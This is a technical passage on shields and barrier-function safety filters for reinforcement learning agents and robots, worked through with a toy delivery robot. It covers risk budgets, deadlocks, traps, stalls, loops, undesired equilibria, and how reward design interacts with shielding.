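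However, a relative threshold does not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which the safest policy reaches a bad state with probability 0.1. The agent can take two optional risks along the way, and a relative shield with a moderate δ permits both. If the agent takes both, it reaches a bad state with probability 0.271.

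Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can keep every policy within the limit without interfering with some safe policy. For example, with a limit of 0.5, a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a bad action that is certain to cause failure. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room has a risk of 0.5, so it is safe. If the shield permits the bad action in both rooms, a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. If the shield blocks the bad action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy. The shield has information only about the room the agent is in, but the policy's risk also depends on what the agent would have done in the other room.

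The shields that Heck and colleagues build always return some choice. When they reject the agent's choice, they restrict the agent to the safest actions in the current state, of which there is always at least one. An "optimistic" version assumes the safest behaviour in the branches the agent did not visit, and can let the total risk exceed the limit. A "pessimistic" version assumes the worst behaviour there. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield with no tolerance for risk.

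Some safe shields cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the two-room model, one of these permits the bad action only in the first room, and another permits it only in the second. Heck and colleagues prove that every model has at least one such shield. If the requirement is to reach a goal rather than to stay safe, a designer can always loosen a correct shield by allowing one more wait.

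### Proving that an action always remains

A specification is satisfiable if the system and the environment can together behave in a way that fulfils it. It is realizable if the system can fulfil it whatever the environment does. A shield needs a realizable specification because it cannot choose what the environment does.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves realizability for a shield with a risk limit p, even when the designer knows the transition probabilities only to within a range. The shield replaces the fixed threshold with a budget, the probability of violation still allowed. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The expected value of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the range, must not exceed the current budget.

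The proof requires a function β that gives an upper bound on the unavoidable risk in each state. In every state that is not yet a violation, some action must keep the worst-case expected value of β at or below its current value. The agent must also give each next state a budget of at least that state's β. If the agent's budget is at least β in the current state, it can always take that action and give each next state exactly its β. The argument is the same as in the closure proof, with "the budget covers the unavoidable risk" in place of "the state is in W". The result holds if β in the starting state is at most p.

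With a budget of 0.05 in the earlier example, the agent can assign 0.5 to the unlucky state and 0 to the safe outcome. The expected budget is 0.04, within the limit. If the agent is unlucky, it arrives with a budget of 0.5 and can still take the least risky action, so there is no deadlock. The overall risk stays below 5 percent. The budget also avoids the dilemma of the two rooms, because the agent must declare in advance which room it will use its risk budget in.

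Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the probabilities from samples, so their guarantee holds with a stated confidence, which was 95 percent in the experiments. With too few samples, the estimated ranges for the probabilities are so wide that β in the starting state exceeds p and no shield can be built, though the designer learns this before deployment. This happened in one version of a Pac-Man game. Shields based on simple point estimates could be built at every sample size, but they often failed to meet the safety threshold when there were few samples.

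Robots with continuous positions and speeds have no finite list of states to check. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) write the rules as formulas in a temporal logic that can express real-valued quantities. Before deployment, a solver checks whether a permitted action exists for every possible observation and every possible content of the shield's memory. In general, this check may never finish, but Kim and colleagues identify a class of formulas for which it always does. Roughly, the class requires that the current state and action fully determine the next values of the environment variables that the rules mention.

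Their navigation robot shows why testing alone is not enough. To stop it from going back and forth, the shield forbids it to repeat an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. Combined with the collision rules, this can use up all the actions. Kim and colleagues divided the possible actions into cells, treated actions in the same cell as repeats, and ran 500 test episodes for each setting:

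| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The numbers count episodes in which the shield found no permitted action. With 30 cells and 100 remembered steps, there were none in 500 episodes, yet the solver showed that this setting is not realizable. A failure rate of about 0.6 percent per episode could still produce 500 episodes without a failure. The solver may also be too strict, since it checks every combination of observation and memory, including some that may never occur in a real run.

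### When the environment leaves the model

Suppose the floor near the door is sometimes wet, so *try* can make the robot slide onto the ledge. If the model leaves this out, the computation is correct for the model and the shield permits *try*, but the real robot can still end up on the ledge, where the shield blocks every action.

Extra transitions in the model are less harmful than missing ones. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield for avoiding bad states remains correct if the model contains every real transition, even if it also contains some that do not exist. A shield that must also keep the goal reachable needs exactly the right set of transitions, though not their probabilities. Extra transitions can still shrink the safe region, because each one gives the environment another move. If the region no longer contains the starting state, there is no shield to deploy. Könighofer and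 colleagues say that the practical solution is then to lower the safety requirements, if possible.

The original guarantee no longer holds outside the safe region. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it hopeless to ensure safety from there and considers only runs that start inside the region. A deployed system still has to act, so its designer needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either taking a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available.

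Braking is a good fallback only where stopping is safe, and Kim and colleagues point out that complex, changing environments do not always offer a safe default action. Choosing the safest action relies on risk estimates from a model that has just proved wrong. It also does not help on the ledge, where *jump* and *slide* are both certain to end in a crash.

*FAITH* (2026), a method for legged and humanoid robots, learns its estimates instead of taking them from an explicit model. Many safety filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which is impossible when no safe action exists. *FAITH* trains a filter that normally makes small corrections. When no action passes its safety test, the filter moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm, without switching to a separate recovery controller. It therefore always produces an action, but the quality of that action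 depends on the learned predictions.

A fallback is more dependable if the designer includes it in the safety computation from the start. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a fallback controller that provides safe actions in a known set of states. The paper counts a policy as safe in a state only if every action the policy might take leads to states where the controller still has a safe action. As long as the model is right, the agent can then switch to the controller at any step. The paper assumes that such a controller already exists.

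## Traps, stalls and loops inside the safe region

An agent that always has a permitted action can still fail to reach its goal. For example, the delivery robot can forever sit in Nook, wait at Depot, or shuttle between Depot and Door. To tell these failures apart, we call the goal reachable from a state if some sequence of permitted actions, with outcomes possible under the model, leads from that state to Goal.

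- A trap is a state in the safe region from which the goal is not reachable. Nook is a trap, because its only action, *wait*, leads back to Nook.
- In a stall, the agent stays in one state for ever although the goal is reachable from it. A robot that always picks *wait* at Depot stalls two steps from Goal.
- In a loop, the agent keeps moving for ever among states from which the goal is reachable, and never arrives. A robot that picks *go* at Depot and *back* at Door does this.

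In a finite model, a run that avoids bad states and deadlocks but never reaches the goal fails in exactly one of these ways. If it enters a trap, every later state is also a trap, because otherwise the goal would have been reachable from the first one. If it never enters a trap, it either eventually stops changing state, which is a stall, or changes state infinitely often, which is a loop. By this definition, a robot that keeps trying a door that never opens also stalls. This section uses the probabilistic version of the example, where the door stays shut forever with probability zero.

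A designer can find traps without knowing the policy by searching backwards from Goal. The search reaches Door, which can lead to Goal, and then Depot, which can lead to Door. It never reaches Nook, so Nook is a trap. Stalls and loops depend on the policy, so one robot may pass through Depot while another stays there forever. Changing the policy can end a stall or a loop, but no policy can get a robot from Nook to Goal.

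### Why the safe region contains traps

The safety game does not depend on the goal. If the parcel's destination were Nook, *hide* would be the only useful action at Depot, yet the safe region and the seven permitted actions would be the same. The safe region includes every place where the agent can stay for ever without harm, even one with no exits.

Designers also often leave the goal out of the model to keep it small. On a 20 × 20 grid, a model that records only a drone's position has 400 states, while one that also records its destination has 160,000. Könighofer and colleagues explain that designers can compute a shield from the smaller model even where the same techniques could not compute the best policy for the task.

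A shield's model can hide a trap if it leaves out relevant features. Suppose the delivery robot can drop its parcel through a grating. Every state without the parcel is then a trap, since the robot has nothing left to deliver. If the model records only the robot's position, "Door with the parcel" and "Door without it" are the same state, so a designer who wanted to exclude the trap could not express it in that model.

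A trap can also be a whole region. Carr and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent's first choice leads to one of three regions. Region A contains neither bad states nor goal states, B always leads to the goal, and C carries a small probability of a bad state. An agent that chooses at random enters B in a third of its episodes. If the agent cannot avoid the risk in C, a safety shield blocks C, and the agent then enters B in half of its episodes. The other half end in A, where the shield never intervenes because there are no bad states.

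### A robot that chooses at random

How often the delivery robot ends up in Nook depends on its policy. At the start of training, it may pick uniformly among its permitted actions. At Depot, waiting only delays the choice between *go* and *hide*, and the robot is equally likely to pick either first. At Door, it picks *try* or *back* with probability 1/2 each, and a try succeeds half the time. Each step at Door therefore takes it to Goal with probability 1/4, takes it to Depot with probability 1/2, and leaves it at Door with probability 1/4. When it leaves Door, it goes to Goal with probability 1/3 and to Depot with probability 2/3.

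Starting from Depot, the robot enters Nook with probability 1/2, reaches Goal with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and returns to Depot with probability 1/3. These probabilities are the same after each return, so the chances of ending in Nook and Goal are in the ratio 1/2 to 1/6. The robot therefore ends in Nook with probability 3/4 and delivers its parcel with probability 1/4. It never crashes, and it reaches Nook or Goal after 3.25 steps on average.

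Repeating the calculation for an unshielded robot that also picks *force* a third of the time at Door shows what the shield changes.

| Choice of actions | Goal | Nook | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all actions | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| Uniform over permitted actions | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The shield doubles the chance of delivery, because half of the probability that went to Crash now goes to Goal. The other half goes to Nook. If the robot returns for a new parcel after every delivery, it never violates safety, but it is certain to end in Nook eventually. The expected number of parcels it delivers before then is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

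Random exploration cures stalls and loops, but near a trap it makes the agent more likely to get stuck. A robot that keeps returning to Depot and trying every action allowed there will eventually hide, which traps it.

### Loops made by the substitute action

A loop can also come from combining a policy and a shield, even when neither contains the loop by itself. Suppose the robot's trained policy always plays *go* at Depot and *force* at Door. Without a shield, the robot crashes on the second step. To prevent this, a post-shield must replace *force* with *try* or *back*. If it always chooses *back*, the robot returns to Depot, goes to Door and picks *force* again, and the cycle repeats forever, with the shield overriding every second action.

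If the rule is to play *try* instead, the robot takes one step to Door and then needs two tries on average, so it delivers the parcel in 3 expected steps. A shield that picks *try* or *back* with equal probability also gets the parcel delivered, but in 7 expected steps. Each step at Door then reaches Goal with probability 1/4, so the robot takes four steps there on average. Two of these send it back to Depot, so it also takes three steps from Depot to Door, counting the first.

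| Substitute for *force* | Expected steps to Goal | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|
| *back* | Never arrives | Every second step, for ever |
| *try* | 3 | 2 on average |
| Coin toss | 7 | 4 on average |

All three shields intervene only when the policy picks *force*, so minimal interference is no reason to prefer one over another. The share of overridden actions is also a poor warning sign, because the shield that delivers fastest overrides two of the three steps in an average delivery, a larger share than the shield that loops.

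A pre-shield lets the agent choose among the safe actions, but the robot still enters the same loop if its next preference after *force* is *back*.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a post-shield pick an action similar to the one the agent chose. Here that would probably mean *try*, which is the right action. But similarity is only a guess at what the agent was trying to do, and it can fail badly. If an obstacle is directly in front of a robot that steers continuously, the safe command most similar to "straight ahead" may be to stop.

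### Barrier filters that stop in front of an obstacle

Engineers who shield such robots commonly use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's position x, chosen so that h(x) ≥ 0 exactly where the robot is safe. At every instant, a filter takes the command of an ordinary controller and changes it as little as possible so that

rate of change of h ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from an obstacle h is large and the condition is loose. On the obstacle's edge h is zero, so the robot may not move any further in.

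Put the goal at (0,0) and a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 at c = (2,0), with h(x) = |x − c|² − 1. Let the robot's velocity equal its command, and let the controller be u = −x, which heads straight for the goal and slows down on the way. A robot arriving along the axis is at some point (s,0) with s > 3. There the rate of change of h is 2(s − 2)u₁, where u₁ is the first component of the velocity, so the filter requires

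u₁ ≥ −α((s − 2)² − 1) / (2(s − 2)).

With α = 1, the controller commands a velocity of −4 at (4,0), but the filter allows only −0.75. At (3.1,0) the filter allows about −0.095. The limit shrinks to zero at (3,0), so the robot approaches that point ever more slowly. At (3,0), the controller commands (−3,0), but the filter allows only velocities whose first component is not negative. The closest of these to (−3,0) is (0,0).

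Control theorists often call this a deadlock, as Reis and Aguiar (2024) do in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*. Here it counts as a stall, because the filter would let the robot slide along the disc or back away, and the goal is still reachable. The robot stops because its command has no sideways component and the smallest correction does not add one.

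A robot slightly off the axis gets past. The filter alters only the part of the velocity that points towards or away from the centre of the disc, and leaves the part that carries the robot around it. Let ρ be the robot's distance from the centre and θ its angle around the centre, measured from the side facing away from the goal. The command −x then gives

rate of change of θ = 2 sin θ / ρ.

If θ starts at zero, it stays zero. Any other small angle grows, roughly like e²ᵗ on the edge of the disc, so the rest point at (3,0) is unstable. A robot that starts off the axis slides round the disc to 120 degrees, at about (1.5, 0.87), where its straight line to the goal just grazes the disc and the filter stops intervening. From the edge, this takes about 4.1 units of time if the robot starts a thousandth of a radian off the axis, and about 7.5 if it starts a millionth off. One unit is the time the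 unobstructed controller takes to cut the distance to the goal to 37 percent of its initial value. Only starts exactly on the axis beyond the disc end at (3,0). A random start almost never lies there, but a noiseless simulation would get stuck if the robot's dock were directly across the disc from the goal.

If commands vary continuously with position, some rest point is unavoidable, because robots on one side of the axis pass the disc on the left, those on the other side pass it on the right, and a robot on the dividing line can do neither. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that, for a bounded, connected obstacle in the plane, if every rest point is either stable or a saddle, which attracts from some directions and repels in others, the saddles outnumber the stable points by one. The single saddle at (3,0) is therefore the best possible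 case for a disc.

Mestres and colleagues also prove that all these rest points lie on the edge of the safe set, where the filter's correction cancels the controlled motion. Their positions do not depend on α or on which suitable h the designer picks, so braking earlier or later does not move the point at (3,0). They can depend on the weights the filter uses to measure the size of its correction. These weights are the continuous counterpart of the rule for choosing a substitute action, but around a bounded obstacle no choice of weights removes every rest point.

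### When the rest point attracts

A stable rest point does more damage, because it captures a whole region of starting positions. In the example, a plausible change to the controller creates one. Let the robot correct its sideways error k times as strongly as its distance, so that u = (−x₁, −k x₂). On the edge of the disc, the angle then changes at the rate

(2 − (k − 1) cos θ) sin θ,

which for small angles is about (3 − k)θ. If k is below 3, small deviations grow as before. If k is above 3, they shrink, and the robot slides back to (3,0) after every small push. With k = 4, this happens to any robot on the edge within about 48 degrees of the axis. Saddles at about (2.67, 0.75) and (2.67, −0.75) mark the ends of that arc, which makes two saddles and one stable point, as the count requires.

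Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, derived a general condition for a related controller. Their controller has no separate command to correct. It looks for a small command that satisfies the barrier condition and also, as a softer demand, lowers a function V that is smallest at the goal. For a robot whose velocity equals its command, the gradients of V and h line up at a rest point on the obstacle's edge, so that ∇V = c∇h for some c ≥ 0. The point is stable if

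H_V − c H_h > 0,

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives and "> 0" means positive definite. Their proof shows that only directions along the edge matter, because the barrier condition already controls movement across it. Along the edge, the test compares how steeply V pulls the robot back with how quickly the obstacle curves away.

In their simulation, V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²) and the obstacle has radius 1.5 and centre (0,3). Their h is half the squared distance from the centre minus a constant, so c equals 3 at the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5). The comparison along the edge gives 6 − 3 = 3, so the point is stable. Even a robot that started at (4,4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal. The same comparison for the disc at (2,0) gives k − 3, which agrees with the calculation above.

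Reis and colleagues rotate V around the goal whenever the robot comes near the obstacle, so that the two gradients never line up. Under their assumptions, they prove that no rest point remains on the edge, which is weaker than proving that the robot reaches the goal from every start. In later work, Reis and Aguiar call V compatible with a set of obstacles if the goal is the only stable rest point, and they reshape V during operation to make it compatible. They warn against the simpler fix of perturbing the safety constraints to free a stuck robot, because this can push a robot on the edge out of the safe set. These rest points, called *undesired equilibria*, also occur in systems far more complex than these robots. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) characterises where they can lie for general systems whose motion depends linearly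 on the command.

An obstacle's shape can make a rest point stable regardless of the controller's gains. Mestres and colleagues consider a peanut-shaped obstacle whose waist lies between the robot and the goal. A robot that approaches the waist stops there, at about (0, 4.96) in their simulation, and the two bulges hold it in place however strongly the controller weights one direction against the other.

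An agent can get stuck even without obstacles. In another of their examples, the safe set is a round room of radius √10 centred at (0,2), and the unfiltered controller would reach the goal at (0,0) by a wide detour. At (3,3), on the wall, it commands (9,3), which points straight into the wall and away from the goal. The filter cancels the command completely, so the agent stops there, and this rest point is stable.

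### Cycles, drift and the choice of controller

Filtered robots can also loop. Mestres and colleagues prove that in two dimensions, with finitely many obstacles, a large enough α rules out cycles, so every bounded run ends at the goal or at a rest point. This result fails in three dimensions. They place a ball of radius 1 at (2,0,0) in the path of a system that approaches the origin while spiralling quickly towards the axis. One run circles the far side of the ball forever at x₁ = 2.4, whatever the value of α.

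The formula for the disc, with k = 6, also gives the rate at which this system's angle θ from the axis changes. The rate is zero on the cycle, at cos θ = 0.4, negative closer to the axis and positive further out. Runs that start just inside the cycle therefore slide to a stable rest point at (3,0,0), and those that start just outside get past the ball. The cycle is unstable, but it bounds a region from which the system never reaches its goal.

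A continuous system can also fail by drifting away without limit, which a finite model cannot do. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a system with just a position and a velocity, which settles at its goal, the origin, like a damped spring when no filter interferes. In one case, the only constraint is that the velocity must be at least x/2 − 1, where x is the position. Every safe state beyond position 2 is then a trap, because the system can stay safe only by moving away from the goal, and it must move faster the further it gets.

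Starts closer to the goal can also fail, depending on α. With α = 0.20, a run recovers if and only if it starts inside a closed orbit around the goal. Runs that start just outside the orbit move away from it and escape. Above α ≈ 0.2955 this orbit no longer exists, and the starts that recover are bounded by a curve of runs that end at the rest point at position 2. If the constraint slopes the other way, or does not depend on position, Kiss and colleagues prove that every start reaches the goal for every positive α. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) characterises the undesired rest points for higher-dimensional linear systems with this kind of straight-line constraint.

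Because the filter and the controller produce these failures together, several groups design both at once. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulate filtered runs and adjust the controller's gains, the value of α and the filter's weights to bring the runs closer to the goal. Throughout the search, they ensure that the controller can still reach the goal without the filter. In their obstacle-avoidance simulations, this removed stable rest points and kept the safety guarantee intact. In the disc example, it would correspond to lowering k from 4 to below 3.

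*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a controller that is safe and stable by itself, so the filter never has to act. Such a controller exists only for some safe sets, and a bounded obstacle rules it out. Tuning cannot always remove a stall either. Mestres and colleagues construct a linear system with fewer control inputs than state dimensions and a hook-shaped obstacle, in which every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal has the same stable rest point. They leave open whether a nonlinear controller could avoid it.

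## What the task reward can and cannot supply

Reinforcement learning changes policies in response to reward, so designers usually rely on the shield for safety and the reward for progress. A robot rewarded for deliveries should then learn to deliver. Part of this reasoning is proven, since a fixed shield does not stop a learner from finding the best policy the shield permits. Whether that policy delivers anything depends on the size of the reward, the penalty for acting and how quickly later rewards lose value.

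### The shield as part of the environment

If a post-shield plays *try* whenever the robot picks *force*, then picking *force* has the same effect as picking *try*, and no action leads to Crash. The robot is still learning in a Markov decision process, but a slightly different one.

Alshiekh and colleagues use this idea to extend convergence results to shielded learning. They build a new decision process whose states pair an environment state with a shield state. A pre-shield removes the blocked actions from this process, while a post-shield keeps them but gives each one the outcomes of its substitute. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore converges on this one.

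The convergence argument requires the shield's behaviour to stay fixed. The shield may choose substitute actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the actions the agent proposed, but those probabilities must not change over time. Some shields do change. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields that tighten or relax their risk threshold as the agent learns, and the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps adapting to the data the agent collects. While a shield is changing, so is the process in which the agent learns, and the argument applies only once the shield has settled.

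The agent must also be able to observe the shield's state. For example, the shield with a ten-step deadline permits eight waits at Depot and then only *go*. If the robot observes only its position, *wait* keeps it at Depot eight times and then moves it to Door. No decision process with a single Depot state can reproduce this. In the longer version of their paper, Alshiekh and colleagues show that the agent does not need to observe the shield's state if the rule restricts each step separately and the environment's state determines the shield's. The delivery robot's original shield meets both conditions.

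*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided it runs through the same filter. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and discounted, that training starts in the safe region, and that the filter interferes minimally. The filter turns any policy into a safe policy with the same return and leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best achievable return in the filtered process equals the best return among safe policies.

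*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar result for shields that tolerate some risk. If the shield's estimate of the unavoidable risk is exact, the best policy under the shield earns the most reward possible within the risk limit. With a looser estimate, this holds only approximately.

Experiments match the theory where the optimum is known. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank, the agent had to keep energy use low, and the test had several local minima where a learner could settle. Shielded and unshielded learners both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

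But all these results compare the learner with the best policy that the shield permits, and a safety shield permits waiting forever. The usual convergence proofs for trial-and-error learning also require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, which traps can prevent. In a simulator, the designer can return the robot to Depot after each episode. A robot that learns in a real building hides once and stays in Nook, and no reward can teach it anything after that.

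### When waiting is the best policy

Suppose *go* and *try* each give a reward of −1 and every other action gives 0. A successful *try* adds R and ends the episode. A robot that goes to the door and keeps trying makes one move and, on average, two tries. Without discounting, its expected return is R − 3, while a robot that waits for ever gets 0. Giving up after a few failed tries can't beat both options, because each failure leaves the robot at Door with the same expected future return. So if R < 3, the best policy is to wait for ever, even though the shield permits a route that succeeds with probability 1.

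Discounting multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is less than 1. Let D be the value, at Door, of trying until the door opens. Each try costs 1, pays R with probability 1/2, and otherwise leaves the robot at Door one step later, so

D = −1 + R/2 + (γ/2)D, which gives D = (R/2 − 1) / (1 − γ/2).

From Depot, setting out is worth −1 + γD. This is positive exactly when

R > 1 + 2/γ.

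With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 3.22, and with γ = 1 it is 3 again. If the door opens with probability p at each step instead of 1/2, the threshold is 1 + 1/(pγ).

| Chance that the door opens | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.22 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 12.1 | 21 |

The distance to the door affects the required reward more than the door itself does. If Depot were 20 moves from Door instead of one, R would have to exceed 22 without discounting, to offset the penalties for 20 moves and two tries. With γ = 0.9, R would have to exceed about 81.5, because the penalties for the first moves are barely discounted, while anything the robot earns at the door is discounted to 12 percent of its value or less. A reward that gets parcels delivered from a nearby depot can therefore leave a robot at a distant one standing still.

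A test can also miss the stall. With R = 2.5 and no discounting, each try costs 1 and returns 1.25 on average, so a robot that starts at Door keeps trying until it delivers. Under the same optimal policy, a robot that starts at Depot never sets out. Hiding also costs nothing and earns nothing, so the reward does not favor Depot over the trap for that robot.

A designer can raise R or penalize delay. Suppose each wait gives a reward of −0.1 and γ is 0.9. Waiting forever then returns −1, and setting out is better whenever D is positive, which lowers the threshold to R = 2. Könighofer and colleagues do something similar in their drone experiments, where every step carries a small negative reward.

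A time penalty can backfire if the training code ends an episode when nothing more can happen. If the episode ends as soon as the robot enters Nook, the penalties stop and hiding returns 0. Hiding then beats waiting. Unless R exceeds 3.22, it also beats delivering, so the penalty moves the robot from the stall into the trap.

### Bonuses along the way

Learning is slow when only the final step is rewarded, so designers often add rewards for partial progress. Suppose R is 4 and γ is 0.9, so that delivering is the best policy and is worth about 0.64 from Depot. The designer then adds a bonus of 1.5 each time the robot arrives at Door from Depot. The robot now gets a net reward of 0.5 for going to Door, and it can walk back with zero reward and repeat the trip. Doing this forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. Delivering is worth only about 2.14 even with the bonus, so the best policy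 is now to loop between Depot and Door forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an infinite run, the discounted extras cancel in pairs, since the term γΦ(s₁) from the first step meets −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state but not on the policy. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus preserves the best policy in every decision process.

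In the example, setting Φ(Door) = 5/3 and Φ = 0 elsewhere gives the same bonus of 1.5 for arriving at Door, but walking back now incurs a penalty of 5/3. Discounted by one step, that penalty is 1.5 and cancels the bonus, so a round trip earns nothing extra and still uses up the robot's move.

The same property limits what shaping can do. If R is 3, waiting forever is the best policy with or without shaping, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Shaping can help a learner find a delivery policy sooner when one is optimal, but to make delivery optimal, the designer has to change the task's own rewards or penalties.

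### Crediting an overridden action

When a post-shield replaces *force* with *try*, the learner has a proposed action, an executed action and one reward. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish four ways to learn from such a step. The learner can assign the outcome to the proposed action, assign it to the proposed action with a penalty subtracted, assign it to the executed action, or learn from both actions, using the penalty for the proposed one and the true outcome for the executed one.

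The substitute also affects what the robot learns. With R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 7.27 at Door. Suppose the robot estimates the value of each action in each state. The table gives the value it eventually learns for *force*.

| Where the outcome goes | Substitute is *try* | Substitute is *back* |
|---|---|---|
| To the proposed action | 7.27 | 4.99 |
| To the proposed action, with a penalty of 10 | −2.73 | −5.01 |
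| To the executed action only | Starting value, for ever | Starting value, for ever |

If the learner credits the outcome to the proposed action and the shield replaces *force* with *try*, the robot learns that *force* is exactly as good as *try* and may keep proposing *force*. This is harmless while the shield stays the same. But if the designer later installs a shield that replaces *force* with *back*, a robot that has settled on *force* will shuttle between Depot and Door forever, although both shields permit the same actions. This is why the optimality theorem requires the same filter in training and in use.

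If the shield substitutes *back* throughout training, the robot learns that *force* is worse than *try* and stops proposing *force*. Training under the shield therefore removes the loop that a fixed policy got stuck in in the previous section, as long as delivery is rewarded.

Crediting only the executed action gives *try* its correct value but never updates the estimate for *force*. If the robot's estimates start at 20, the estimate for *force* stays at 20, which is higher than every correct estimate at Door. With *back* as the substitute, the robot then loops, apart from occasional random actions. A pre-shield avoids this problem if the learner also excludes blocked actions when estimating the value of the next state. Krasowski and colleagues give the corrected update rule for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns such estimates.

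A penalty teaches the robot to stop proposing blocked actions, and it doesn't change which safe policy is best, because that policy never proposes a blocked action. Exploration can still trigger the penalty, though. Suppose the robot picks *force* by accident on one step in five at Door, the shield substitutes *try*, and each override incurs a penalty d. The robot spends two steps at Door on average, so going there is worth R − 3 − 0.4d without discounting. With d = 10, the break-even reward rises from 3 to 7. A robot whose algorithm evaluates its actual behaviour, accidents included, then learns to wait at Depot even when R is 5. It avoids Door because the shield intervenes there, and Door is the only way to the goal.

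The experimental evidence on penalties is mixed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world with a moving opponent, the penalised learners missed the best path. But Krasowski and colleagues found that penalising every intervention improved training on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. The tasks may explain the difference. A quadrotor that hovers well stays away from the places where the shield intervenes, so avoiding them helps with the task, whereas in the grid world the best path may pass close to the opponent.

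With continuous actions, substituting the nearest safe command has a further side effect, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls *action aliasing*. The filter replaces many different unsafe commands with the same safe command, so they all earn the same reward, however far each was from being safe. At the point (3,0) on the edge of the disc obstacle, the commands (−3,0) and (−0.1,0) both become (0,0). If the learner credits the outcome to the command it proposed, the reward is flat across these commands and gives no indication of which direction is better. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction restores a slope, but the slope only leads the learner back towards commands the filter allows, such as stopping, and not around the disc.

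The action a shield substitutes also affects what the agent explores. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection makes the agent try actions on the boundary of the safe set disproportionately often, and that a fixed failsafe action such as braking is also tried too often. Picking a random safe action spreads exploration evenly but adds randomness. In their benchmark, replacing unsafe actions did best on average over five learning algorithms, ahead of projection and masking.

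### What the experiments measured

The clearest measurement of a shield's drawbacks comes from a drone test by Könighofer and colleagues. A simulated drone had to deliver a package without hitting a building, and in each grid cell the wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing it off course. Pre-shields limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

| Agent | Route learned | Learning and reward |
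|---|---|---|
| No shield | Shortest, through the narrowest gap, with a relatively high crash risk | Slower and lower than with the 0.03 and 0.05 shields |
| Risk limit 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Fastest, with the highest reward |
| Risk limit 0 | Longest, all the way round the building | Lower final reward |

More training would not close the gap for the zero-risk drone, because its shield blocks the passage between the buildings. As the theory predicts, the drone learned the best route available to it, which is long. It still delivered its package, but a longer route, like a more distant depot, raises the reward needed to make delivery worthwhile. A strict enough shield could therefore make the drone stay where it is, even if it could still reach the goal.

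*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, June 2026) reports two tests in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and averages five training runs for each setting. In the first test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With a shield set to a risk limit of either 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high reward early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

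In the second test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, with a shield that allowed no risk and treated the opponent as adversarial. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught, and −0.01 for each step. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low.

These results support the usual division of labour, but the rewards made that division easy to achieve. Beside the lava, moving carried no penalty, so any policy that usually reached the goal earned more than standing still. In the second test, the penalty of 0.01 per step also applied to idle steps, and the reward of 1 for finishing offsets the penalties for up to 100 steps. Both rewards are far from the point where waiting would earn more than moving. Both papers also plot reward and safety violations but not the share of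 episodes in which the agent finished its task, so any drop in completion caused by a shield would show up only indirectly.

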